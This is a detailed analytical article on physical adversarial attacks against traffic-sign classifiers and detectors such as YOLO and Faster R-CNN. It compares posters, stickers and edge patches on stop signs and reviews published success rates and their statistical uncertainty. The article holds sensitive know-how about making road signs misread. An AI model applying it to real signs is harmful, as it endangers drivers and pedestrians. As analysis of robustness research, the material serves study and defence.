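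The comparison also depends on the norm. In the equal-gradient example, the sticker perturbation is 8.3 times as large as the poster perturbation by L-infinity, 2.9 times as large by L2 and the same size by L1. The sticker would look much weaker under an equal L-infinity budget, but there might be no difference under an equal L1 budget.

### Why the stickers came out black and white

The linear formula also helps explain why the stickers that RP2 produced for one classifier were solid black and solid white rectangles. If each pixel's contribution is proportional to its change, the attack works best when it changes each pixel as far as the limit allows. When the penalty is weak, the only limit left is the range from black to white. Evtimov and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that the small region made large changes necessary, with black for a large subtraction and white for a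 large addition.

The formula allows any mixture of black and white pixels, so the solid colour of each rectangle probably comes from averaging over many views. The sign shifts slightly and changes size from view to view, so fine detail lands on different pixels each time, while a solid block stays in roughly the same place.

The limited range of brightness also restricts the attack, mainly for stickers. An attacker can darken the white letters on a stop sign but can't brighten them, even if the gradient points that way. A pixel near the middle of the range can't change by 133 steps in either direction, because it is fewer than 133 steps from both black and white. Almost any pixel has room for the poster's change of 16 steps. With average gradients, the sticker in the example therefore couldn't fully match the poster on many backgrounds, whatever colours the attacker used.

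### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), its error grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so doubling the change doubles the estimated effect but roughly quadruples the error. In the equal-gradient example, the sticker and poster have the same estimated effect, but the sticker's error is about eight times the poster's if each pixel's error depends only on its own change and the errors add up. The sticker's true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

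Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that the neglected terms could dominate for changes of any real size, but their experiments strongly suggested that these terms don't. They deliberately studied changes that people can barely see, so their results support using the formula for a faint poster much more than for a white rectangle on a red sign.

RP2 averages the gradient over views, which complicates the estimate further. Suppose brightening a certain pixel helps the attack at 5 metres, with a gradient of 2, and hurts it at 20 metres, with a gradient of −1. The average is only 0.5, so changing the pixel helps a physical attack much less than a digital attack on the close-up picture. A region has to be influential from most viewpoints to be a good place for a sticker.

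Perturbations that cover a small area are also more fragile once printed. Evtimov and colleagues believe the poster worked so well because it changed many pixels, so much of the pattern survived resizing and viewing from an angle. The linear formula leaves out this advantage because it assumes every change reaches the model intact.

Finally, raising the loss does not always raise the success rate, because the attack has already succeeded once the label changes. If a poster is much stronger than necessary, the attacker can shrink it considerably before the success rate changes, but if it barely works, a small reduction in area could make it fail from many viewpoints.

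### Random directions, random pixels and chosen patches

Two theoretical papers estimate how much a restriction hinders an attack without assuming equal gradients. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) treats an image with d pixel values as a point in d-dimensional space. An m-dimensional subspace is the set of all perturbations that an attacker can build by mixing m fixed patterns. The paper uses random patterns, each of which normally changes every pixel.

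The main result compares the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the label with the smallest that does so within the random subspace, both measured by the L2 norm. With high probability, the second is larger by a factor of about √(d/m), so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as large.

For a linear classifier, the most efficient perturbation points along the gradient. A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length, and so about √(m/d) of its length. An attacker limited to that subspace therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times larger. This factor is fairly exact for m of at least 250, where the correction that Fawzi and colleagues apply to the squared size lies between 0.8 and 1.3.

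Neural networks are not linear, so the theorem for them requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. The average measured perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. One of the networks was trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the crops that Evtimov and colleagues gave their classifier.

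A mask over part of an image also defines a subspace, spanned by m patterns that each change only one pixel. If the square-root rule applied to the invented crop, confining the attack to the octagon would require a perturbation 1.1 times as large as a whole-image one, and confining it to the 102-pixel sticker would require one 3.2 times as large.

Unlike a random subspace, a patch of pixels captures whatever share of the gradient lies beneath it, which could be nearly all or nearly none. Random patterns spread over the whole image, so almost any set of them captures close to the average share. Fawzi and colleagues tried one structured case, building perturbations from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network misread the picture even though the words were invisible. They acknowledge in a footnote that this example departs from their theory, and suggest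 that the rule holds approximately when a subspace has statistics close to those of a random one. But the copies were scattered across the image, whereas a sticker stays in one place.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested a restriction closer to a mask in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They let the attack change only a random selection of the image's pixel values and measured how often it succeeded. With an L-infinity limit, success depended almost entirely on the limit multiplied by the share of values that the attack could change, so halving the share had the same effect as halving the limit. With an L2 limit, it depended on the limit multiplied by the square root of the share. Both results match the linear calculation, and they held for three networks, including one tested on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled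 pictures.

Godfrey and colleagues also found that the success rate dropped significantly only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the values. This fits the point about spare strength, since a digital attack on a large photograph usually has plenty of it. The 10% figure doesn't give a safe sticker size, because it depends on the limits they tested and because the values the attack could change were scattered over the picture instead of forming a patch.

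They add that a well-chosen subspace can probably do better than a random one, and most attackers do choose. Assume again that the invented sticker's 102 pixels have three times the sign's average gradient, and that the rest of the sign shares the remainder equally. Under an L2 limit, the best sticker perturbation then needs a norm only 1.2 times that of the best poster perturbation. With 102 pixels picked at random from the sign, the factor would be about 2.9. However, a mask shaped like words, or one confined to the edge of the sign to avoid notice, may capture less of the gradient than random pixels would.

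The random results are therefore a baseline. If stickers on an influential region lose much less than the rule predicts, placement is probably the reason. If they lose more, the cause may be poor placement, the limited range of brightness, or detail that the camera failed to capture.

### A tight crop and a full scene

The same limit means something very different for a detector. YOLO v2's grid of 19 by 19 cells corresponds to an input of 608 by 608 pixels, or 369,664 in all. If the stop sign in the scene is 40 pixels wide, its octagon covers about 1,325 pixels, or 0.36% of the picture.

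| | 32 by 32 crop | 608 by 608 scene |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture that the sign covers | 82.8% | 0.36% |
| Extra strength needed per pixel, with equal gradients | 1.2 times | 279 times |
| Extra L2 size needed, by the square-root rule | 1.1 times | 17 times |

Confining an attack to the sign removes few of the pixels available for attacking a classifier, but almost all of those available for attacking a detector. If the gradient were equally large at every pixel, a poster could not match even the faintest whole-scene attack on a detector. To match a change of one brightness step in every pixel of the scene, the poster would have to change each of its own pixels by 279 steps, and only 255 are available.

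But equal gradients are much less plausible in a full scene than in a crop. The stop-sign probability in a box over the sign presumably depends far more on the sign than on clouds in a distant corner. If the sign held half of the total gradient, a poster would need only twice the strength of a whole-scene attack instead of 279 times. The true factor lies between 2 and 279, but we can't find it from this calculation.

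The size of the input also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many common networks, before training, the typical gradient at each pixel is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, and their experiments suggest that this pattern survives ordinary training. The scene has 361 times as many pixels as the crop, so a typical pixel would have about one-nineteenth of the influence. A whole-image attack changes every pixel, so its total effect at the same strength would still be about 19 times larger in the scene. A poster covers 1,325 pixels in the scene and 848 in the crop, so by the same rough estimate its effect would be about 12 times smaller in the scene. The proof concerns classifiers, so applying it to a detector is an extrapolation, and the estimate again ignores any concentration of gradients on the sign.

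The sign's size in the image also depends on distance. With a camera that has a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a U.S. stop sign is about 40 pixels wide at 10 metres and 20 pixels wide at 20 metres. At 20 metres, the whole sign covers 0.09% of the image, and a sticker on 12% of its face covers about 40 pixels. When researchers test a classifier on images cropped to the sign, a distant sign still has less real detail, but the altered area remains the same share of the model's input.

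## Photographs and drive-by video: attacks on sign classifiers

Researchers printed whole-image perturbations on paper before anyone put an adversarial poster or sticker on a road sign. The prints often fooled a model when the camera faced the page squarely, but changing the distance could remove the effect. Later posters and stickers fooled small sign classifiers from most of the positions tested. By then researchers had changed both how they computed the pattern and the area it covered, so the change in area alone can't explain the improvement.

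### Printed pictures, background included

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether a faint digital perturbation survives printing and photography. They took everyday pictures from ImageNet and changed each pixel by at most ε brightness steps out of 255, with ε between 2 and 16. They printed each altered picture next to the original on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, indoors and roughly straight on. Codes in the corners of each page let a program crop and straighten the pictures before Inception v3 classified them. Each test used 102 pictures.

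They compared three ways of computing the perturbation. The fast method takes one full-size step, brightening or darkening each pixel according to the sign of its gradient. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The least-likely class method also takes small steps, but it aims for the label that the model considers least probable. These are the results for ε = 16:

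| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photography. The least-likely class method fooled the model with almost every digital image, but nearly three quarters of those attacks stopped working once the images were printed and photographed. The fast method, the weakest on digital images, was the strongest after printing and photography. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

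Digital edits to another 1,000 pictures support this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of successful attacks by the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90% of the iterative methods' successes. Fainter perturbations also survived less often. At ε = 2, the fast method's destruction rate was 61.1%.

The team also selected pictures on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence. This reduced the fast method's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the rates for the two iterative methods to 60.0% and 87.5%. An attacker therefore can't assume that a high-confidence digital attack will still work when the image is printed.

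These figures somewhat overstate the attacks' success, because the model also misread about a fifth of the photographs of clean prints in the fast-method test. It would probably have misread some of the altered prints even without the alterations. The success formula in the RP2 tests excludes such cases.

The larger limitation for road signs is that the printed background never changed and the corner codes kept every crop aligned. Wiyatno and colleagues note that such prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera and the lighting, distance and angle vary little. But Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the printer or the camera when they computed the perturbations, so a more specialised attack might succeed more often.

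### Stop-sign prints at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how changes in distance affect attacks. They photographed 180 real stop signs from a car and cropped the pictures close to the sign. They computed perturbations for 100 crops against the YOLO detector and for another 30 against a sign classifier they had trained. They used the fast method, the basic iterative method and an optimisation method called L-BFGS.

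They printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. If the sign filled the width of the sheet, this was equivalent to photographing a full-size U.S. stop sign from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres. They tested all the photographs on YOLO, so the results for prints designed to fool the classifier show how well those attacks transfer to a different model.

| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
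|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the detector: clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Aimed at the classifier: clean | 67% | 30% |
| Fast | 47% | 7% |
| Basic iterative | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The iterative prints aimed at the detector more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues conclude that distance destroys the perturbation. But the fast prints aimed at the classifier worked better from farther away, reducing detection by 30% at 0.5 metres and by 77% at 1.5 metres, relative to clean prints. Lu and colleagues attribute this to their coarser pattern, which the camera can still resolve from a distance. Each pattern seems to have a range at which it works best, so a test at one distance can make it look stronger or weaker than it is.

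The paper's title overstates these results. YOLO detected only 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections to suppress. The attack on the detector was also inefficient because it tried to push the entire output towards zero, including the box coordinates. Lu and colleagues concede that much of this effort went into irrelevant values.

A likely weakness of these attacks is that each pattern was computed from a single picture, with no attempt to make it work from other distances. Faintness can't explain why all of them failed. Evtimov and colleagues later described the changes as imperceptible, but the fast and iterative methods could change a pixel by up to 51 brightness steps, about three times Kurakin and colleagues' largest limit. The area can't explain the failures either, because the crops were tight and most of each perturbation was on the sign. This makes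 the prints closer to posters than to attacks on a whole street scene.

Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a webcam on the windshield recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered prints. In one case, it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. The paper gives no frame counts for these drives, so we can't calculate a success rate. Lu and colleagues end by asking whether anyone can make an example that works under most viewing conditions.

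### Patterns computed for many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that the answer is yes, using a method called Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a set of transformations that the camera or the scene might apply, such as rotation, scaling, changes in brightness and noise. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and t a random transformation, EOT looks for the x′ that maximises

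average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

The first term rewards a high probability of the target class after the transformation, and the second penalises visible changes. At each step, the program draws new transformations and computes the gradient through them. RP2 also averages over views, but includes real photographs among them.

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a random target label for each, and tested each altered picture under 1,000 random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label for 96.4% of a picture's transformed versions. The perturbations covered the whole image and were tested only in simulation.

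The team then confined the perturbation to the surface of three-dimensional objects. The simulation placed each object at random positions and angles in front of solid backgrounds of varying colour, so the pattern's effect couldn't depend on what was behind the object. The average success rate was 83.4% across 200 combinations of object and target. Success rates varied much more between designs than they had for the flat pictures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4.

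Two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, were 3D-printed and photographed 100 times each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. It labelled the turtle correctly in two photographs and the baseball in ten, so the untargeted success rates were 98% and 90%.

The gap between 96.4% and 83.4% does not show how much losing the background reduced the attack's success, even though the classifier was the same. The objects also had to fool it under three-dimensional rotation and perspective, which are harder to withstand than changes to a flat picture. The average perturbation per pixel was also about 100 times larger for the objects, measured in a colour space designed to match human perception. Athalye and colleagues explain that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The experiment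 does show that an attack confined to the object can work from most viewpoints.

### RP2 on two sign classifiers

Evtimov and colleagues tested RP2 on full-size road signs. One of their classifiers, LISA-CNN, distinguishes 17 types of U.S. sign and was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures. The other, GTSRB-CNN, distinguishes 43 types of German sign and was 95.7% accurate. The team had no German stop signs, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's training and test data with U.S. ones. Both classifiers take crops of 32 by 32 pixels.

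The stationary tests used 15 photographs of each altered sign. Five were taken from 5 feet, at angles from straight on to 60 degrees. Three angles were used at 10 feet and two each at 15 and 20 feet, and the photographs from 25, 30 and 40 feet were straight on. LISA-CNN classified the clean signs correctly from every position.

| Classifier and attack | Target | Targeted successes | 95% interval | Mean target confidence |
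|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN: stop-sign poster | Speed Limit 45 | 15/15 | 80–100% | 80.5% |
| LISA-CNN: "LOVE HATE" stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 10/15 | 42–85% | 47.9% |
| LISA-CNN: art stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 15/15 | 80–100% | 62.4% |
| LISA-CNN: Right Turn poster, only the arrow altered | Stop | 11/15 | 48–89% | about 32% |
| GTSRB-CNN: art stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 12/15 | 55–93% | about 90% |

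Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The two approximate averages come from the results Evtimov and colleagues list for each successful photograph. The published 47.9% for the lettered stickers is hard to explain, because the ten successes in the same list average about 56%. Confidence is a poor way to compare the two classifiers, because the art stickers worked less often on GTSRB-CNN than on LISA-CNN but produced higher confidence in the target label when they worked.

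The untargeted rates are higher than the targeted rates in three cases. LISA-CNN classified one photograph of the sign with lettered stickers as Yield, which brings the misclassifications to 11 out of 15. It misclassified the altered Right Turn sign every time, usually as Stop and otherwise as Added Lane or Yield. GTSRB-CNN classified one photograph of the sign with art stickers as Keep Right, which brings the misclassifications to 13 out of 15.

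The results by distance reveal a pattern that the totals hide:

| Distance | Poster, mean target confidence | Art stickers, mean target confidence | "LOVE HATE" stickers, successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 74% | 47% | 1 of 5 |
| 10 feet | 90% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| 15 to 40 feet | 81% | 72% | 7 of 7 |

The lettered stickers failed only at close range. Their overall success rate of 67% is low partly because a third of the photographs were taken from 5 feet, where a moving car would have little time to react to the sign. From 15 feet or more, they succeeded as often as the other two designs. Their success rate in a drive-by test might therefore have been well above 67%, but the team did not run one.

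### The drive-by videos

For the drive-by tests, the team filmed two approaches to each sign with a phone camera, starting about 250 feet away. LISA-CNN classified every sampled frame correctly in the baseline videos of a clean stop sign.

| Classifier and attack | Targeted successes | Rate | 95% interval if frames were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN: poster | 37/37 frames | 100% | 91–100% |
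| LISA-CNN: art stickers | 28/33 frames | 84.8% | 69–93% |
| GTSRB-CNN: art stickers | 28/32 frames | 87.5% | 72–95% |

Evtimov and colleagues traced the stickers' failures to frames taken less than about 5 feet from the sign. They argue that these failures hardly matter, since by then the car can no longer stop in time. The failures also fit the stationary results, in which the classifier's confidence in the art stickers' target was lowest at 5 feet. Without those frames, the stickers did as well as the poster on LISA-CNN. The team suggests that an attacker who needed those frames could include closer photographs in the optimisation.

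The number of frames is surprisingly low. At 20 miles an hour, the top speed tested, 250 feet takes about 8.5 seconds. A phone recording 30 frames a second would capture about 256 frames, so sampling every tenth frame of two videos should give about 51, and more at lower speeds. Perhaps the camera recorded at a lower rate, or the team left out distant frames in which the sign was too small to crop. If distant frames were left out, the attack success rates are weaker evidence about long range than the 250-foot starting point suggests.

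### How precise the rates are

The intervals in the two tables are Wilson intervals, which give a plausible range for the true success rate behind a small count. For an observed rate p in n trials, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 15 out of 15 a range of 100% to 100%, as if 15 photographs could rule out any failure. The Wilson interval puts the lower limit at 80%. With 10 out of 15, the range runs from 42 to 85%, so the lettered stickers could fail more often than they succeed or could come close to the other designs.

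The team photographed each sign from the same 15 positions. In five of them, the poster succeeded and the lettered stickers failed; in the other ten, the two designs had the same outcome. If the designs were equally effective and the positions independent, all five differences would favor the same design about one time in 16. The art stickers outperformed the lettered ones in the same five positions, so the same figure applies. This suggests a real difference, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because four of the five positions were at the same distance.

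Video frames are even less independent, because consecutive frames show the same sign in almost the same light from almost the same place. If the outcomes of any two frames in a video had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the standard correction for grouped samples would divide the number of frames by 1 + (frames per video − 1) × 0.2. The 33 frames of the art stickers would count as about eight independent frames, and the interval would widen to roughly 50 to 97%. The five failures all came from the end of the approach, so they are also closer to one or two independent events than to five.

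These intervals don't account for variation between prints, because each rate comes from one poster or one set of stickers, placed carefully by its designers. Another copy, cut slightly differently or printed on another machine, might succeed more or less often.

### What the poster and sticker comparison isolates

On LISA-CNN, the poster and the art stickers both succeeded from all 15 positions, so their success rates don't show which attack was stronger, though a slightly harder test could have. The confidence scores suggest that the poster was stronger. The target label's smallest lead over Stop was 39 percentage points with the poster and only 6 with the art stickers (at 5 feet and 45 degrees).

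Even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of area, because the stickers also changed the pixels they covered much more strongly. The materials differed too, since even the unaltered areas of the poster were paper, whereas the stickers left most of the real sign exposed. The team photographed an unaltered print as the poster's baseline, which accounted for the paper's effect on the clean reading. That control doesn't show whether the perturbation would have worked equally well on the reflective surface of a real sign.

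Evtimov and colleagues also improved the stickers by trial and error, and say that enlarging them and switching to photo paper led to the reported success rates. They describe no similar adjustments to the poster, so the comparison is between improved stickers and what may have been a first attempt at a poster. The enlarged stickers also covered more of the sign than the optimised mask did.

The comparison between the two sticker designs comes closer to isolating placement, because both put strong changes on part of a real sign. The art stickers covered regions that strongly influenced the classifier, and they succeeded in 15 positions, compared with 10 for the letter stickers. This is reasonable evidence that placement matters as well as area. But the designs also differed in shape, and the paper doesn't report how much of the sign each covered. Thin letter strokes may lose more detail than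 solid rectangles when the program shrinks a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, wherever they are on the sign.

The poster attack on the Right Turn sign also used a small mask. It reached its target class less often than the stop-sign poster did, and with much lower confidence. The smaller area may be one reason, but the sign, the target class and the penalty on perturbation strength also differed. Evtimov and colleagues also suspect that warning signs are easy to confuse with one another, since three of the four images that missed the target were classified as Added Lane, another warning sign.

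The 2017 tests did not include a whole-image attack, so they don't show how much success an attacker loses by leaving the background alone. With such tight crops, a whole-image attack would probably have added little. The results suggest only that perturbing the sign alone is often enough to fool these two classifiers.

### Manual crops and small models

Cropping by hand probably also helped the attack, because it kept the sign in about the same position as in the pictures used to optimise the perturbation. A car has to crop the sign automatically, and its software may include more background or cut off an edge.

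When the team later tried looser crops, the art stickers' targeted success rate was 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, compared with 100% and 80% in the stationary tests with careful crops. Looser cropping therefore appears to have lowered the rate by 30 and 20 percentage points, more than the difference between the poster and the art stickers in either kind of test. Some of these failures may still have produced a wrong label other than the target, so untargeted success could have dropped less.

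There is no matching result for the poster. In theory, it should tolerate a shifted crop better than the stickers do, because it changes more pixels and the wrong label outscores the correct one by a larger margin. If so, the manual crops made the stickers' disadvantage look smaller than it is.

The classifiers were also small, even for 2017. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers with about 717,000 weights between them, and the team trained it on 4,083 pictures, only 114 of which showed Speed Limit 45, the target of the attacks. Such a model may depend heavily on a few regions of the sign, which would make stickers covering those regions more effective. A larger model trained on more varied pictures, including dirty and partly covered signs, might rely on more of the sign. The RP2 results are good evidence that physical stickers can work on a real sign, but their exact success rates shouldn't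 be applied to current systems.

### Edge patches on larger classifiers

*The Outline of Deception*, published in December 2025, describes a more recent physical test. Its attack changes a thin ring around the edge of the sign and leaves the central symbol unchanged. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and a neural network generates a pattern for the ring that resembles the sign's colours and texture. The ring's width is 4% of the picture's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average.

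The researchers trained four classifiers on a dataset of 58 types of traffic sign, using inputs of 128 by 128 pixels. One has the GTSRB-CNN architecture, and the others are the general-purpose image networks MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50. All four were at least 96% accurate on ordinary pictures. In digital white-box tests, the attack's best untargeted success rates were between 80% and 92%.

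For the physical test, the researchers chose patterns computed on GTSRB-CNN that had transferred well to the other models. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four models correctly classified prints of the same signs without the patterns.

| Model tested | Physical untargeted success rate |
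|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (white-box) | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 (transfer) | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 (transfer) | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 (transfer) | 43.3% |

The white-box rate is close to the 80% for RP2's art stickers on the 2017 version of GTSRB-CNN, but the edge patches had an easier task because any wrong label counted as a success. For a sign as wide as a U.S. stop sign, the farthest photographs are equivalent to a distance of about 5.4 metres (18 feet), compared with 40 feet in the RP2 tests. Even within this short range, success fell with distance, although it stayed about the same across the three angles. The researchers suggest that the small prints and the resulting loss of image quality contributed to the decline.

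The physical rate is also higher because the researchers printed patterns that had already succeeded digitally. On an arbitrary sign, an attack would have to succeed digitally and then still work when printed. Multiplying GTSRB-CNN's best digital rate of 84% by the physical rate of 78% gives about 66%, which may still be too high if the patterns that transferred best were also the most robust on paper.

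Unlike the RP2 tests, the transfer tests used patterns computed on a different model from the one under attack. These patterns still succeeded in about half of the photographs. However, all four models had been trained on the same dataset, and an attacker couldn't assume that an unknown car's model had been trained on it too.

The test used prints of complete pictures, like Kurakin and colleagues' pages, rather than a ring fitted to the edge of a real sign. It therefore leaves out errors in cutting and alignment, which could matter more for a narrow ring than for a large rectangle. It also doesn't show how the pattern would look on camera next to the reflective surface of a metal sign.

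In the study's digital tests on ResNet18, the edge patch succeeded about as often as PGD, a standard iterative attack that could change the whole picture, and more often than a square patch of 24 by 24 pixels. Both patches were confined to the sign. The edge patch matched PGD even though its average change across all pixels in the picture was about 40% smaller. This could be because the edge of a sign influences the classifier more than an average pixel does. But the two attacks also differed in how much they could change each pixel, and only the edge patch had to withstand random rotations and lighting changes during its optimisation.

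This test did not include a poster attack. None of the experiments described here compared whole-image, poster and sticker attacks on one model under the same physical conditions.

The same study did vary the area alone, using rings 2%, 4% and 6% as wide as the picture. The digital success rate on ResNet18 rose with the width. For a round sign that fills the picture, with the ring just inside its edge, widening the ring from 2% to 6% increases the altered area from about 6% to about 18% of the pixels. The researchers chose 4% because a wider ring began to cover the symbol that drivers need to see.

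## Video tests: attacks on object detectors

The RP2 posters and stickers fooled classifiers that received images already cropped to the sign. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, which had to locate the sign as well as label it, on the RP2 team's photographs and drive-by videos. YOLO finds and labels objects in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then labels each region. Both detectors were pretrained, with no adversarial signs in their training data.

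Both detectors found the stop sign in every still picture. In the videos, they detected signs with posters or stickers about as well as clean ones. YOLO lost distant signs earlier than Faster R-CNN did, but it did better on the full-resolution videos that the RP2 team supplied.

Lu and colleagues give no frame counts. They write that there is "no point in significance testing" because the effects are so strong, and they offer the videos as evidence. The videos can rule out an attack that hides the sign in most frames, but they are weaker evidence against a moderate effect, since a viewer might not notice if YOLO detected a clean sign in 90% of frames and an altered one in 80%.

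### Why the crop made the attack easier

Lu and colleagues argue that cropping tightly around the sign and resizing the crop to a fixed square removes most of the changes in size and slant that a pattern would undergo on a road.

A detector's own boxes are less accurate. Researchers score a box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A common rule accepts scores of at least 0.5. Suppose the predicted box is a square of the right size, with side s, but sits too far to one side by a distance d:

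intersection over union = s(s − d) ÷ s(s + d) = (s − d) ÷ (s + d)

A detector's box still counts as correct when it is off by a third of the sign's width. In a crop 32 pixels wide, that shifts every sticker by about 11 pixels. The RP2 team's own test with looser crops supports the argument that imprecise boxes weaken the attack, since the art stickers' success rate fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. But the stickers still worked at least 60% of the time, so imprecise boxes alone probably don't explain why the detectors were unaffected.

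Lu and colleagues give the classifiers' small input of 32 by 32 pixels as another reason, since it leaves fewer pixels to change. Each prediction in the YOLO version they describe draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels of an image 448 pixels wide. This difference matters less when the sign is far away. In such an image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 10 metres away is only about 30 pixels wide, so the detector has no more detail of the sign than the classifiers had.

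Finally, the label a detector gives a bounding box can depend on pixels outside the box, and an attacker confined to the sign can't change those pixels. Lu and colleagues leave open how much this helps the detector.

They also found the RP2 result itself puzzling. For one pattern to work across many distances and angles, the network has to make the same kind of mistake in all those views, and it isn't obvious why training would produce such consistent errors. They preferred the explanation that the crop had removed the variation. But an attacker searches specifically for patterns that work across views, so such patterns can be rare and still be useful. Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle showed that they exist for classifiers.

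The main limitation of the rebuttal is that it used patterns the RP2 team had computed for two small classifiers. Running those patterns on YOLO and Faster R-CNN was a transfer test, which can't show whether patterns computed for the detectors would fool them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Within two months, members of the same group had made new signs to attack detectors. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), these signs fooled Faster R-CNN and also worked unmodified on YOLO v2, but the attack needed large, visible changes to the sign. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) object that the sign had so little contrast with its background that even people found it hard to see.

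### Poster and stickers on the same detectors

In December 2017, the RP2 team (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues) responded with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. The note describes a short video in which YOLO v2 detected a sign with stickers only when the camera was close, but it gives no success rates.

The full 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues contains the most closely matched comparison of a poster and stickers. They computed both patterns on YOLO v2 with the version of RP2 that lowers the stop-sign score in every box. The poster's mask covered the whole octagon. The stickers were two rectangles, one at the top of the sign and one at the bottom. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, put the stickers' area at 20 to 25% of the sign.

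The team filmed each sign for several seconds, indoors and outdoors, starting 30 feet away and stopping when the sign had left the picture completely. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
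| YOLO v2 (white-box), indoors | 202/236 (85.6%) | 210/247 (85.0%) | 1 point |
| YOLO v2 (white-box), outdoors | 156/215 (72.5%) | 146/230 (63.5%) | 9 points |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer), indoors | 189/220 (85.9%) | 146/248 (58.9%) | 27 points |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer), outdoors | 84/209 (40.2%) | 47/249 (18.9%) | 21 points |

Indoors, against the detector the attacker knew, stickers that left at least three quarters of the sign uncovered were almost as successful as the poster. If every pixel of the sign had equal influence, the stickers would have needed to change each pixel they covered four to five times as much as the poster did to match it. They probably came close because they used stronger colours, covered influential regions, or both.

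Limiting the perturbation to a smaller area reduced success far more on Faster R-CNN. The stickers' success rate was 69% of the poster's indoors and only 47% of it outdoors. A likely reason is that a small mask limits the perturbation to the regions that matter most to one model. Another model may rely more on the lettering or the sides of the octagon, which a poster alters but stickers at the top and bottom do not. Eykholt and colleagues don't test this explanation.

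These rates are less certain than several hundred frames would suggest. If the frames were independent, the 95% interval for the outdoor difference on YOLO v2 would run from about 0 to 18 percentage points. But each rate seems to come from a single short recording. If the correlation between frames were 0.2, as in the earlier example, a recording of 230 frames would provide only as much information as about five independent frames, and no single difference in the table would be statistically clear.

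The transfer gap appears both indoors and outdoors, which gives the result some support beyond its frame counts. The indoor videos produced almost no gap on YOLO v2, so the sticker video can't simply have been easier for detectors in general. The paper says both detectors processed the same videos, yet the outdoor sticker video has 230 frames in one table and 249 in the other. This difference is too small to explain the transfer gap.

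### When the stickers leave the picture

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the stickers were especially ineffective once part of the sign had left the camera's view. As a sticker leaves the frame, most of the sign still visible is unaltered, and YOLO v2 detected it very often. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because any visible part of it still carried some of the pattern.

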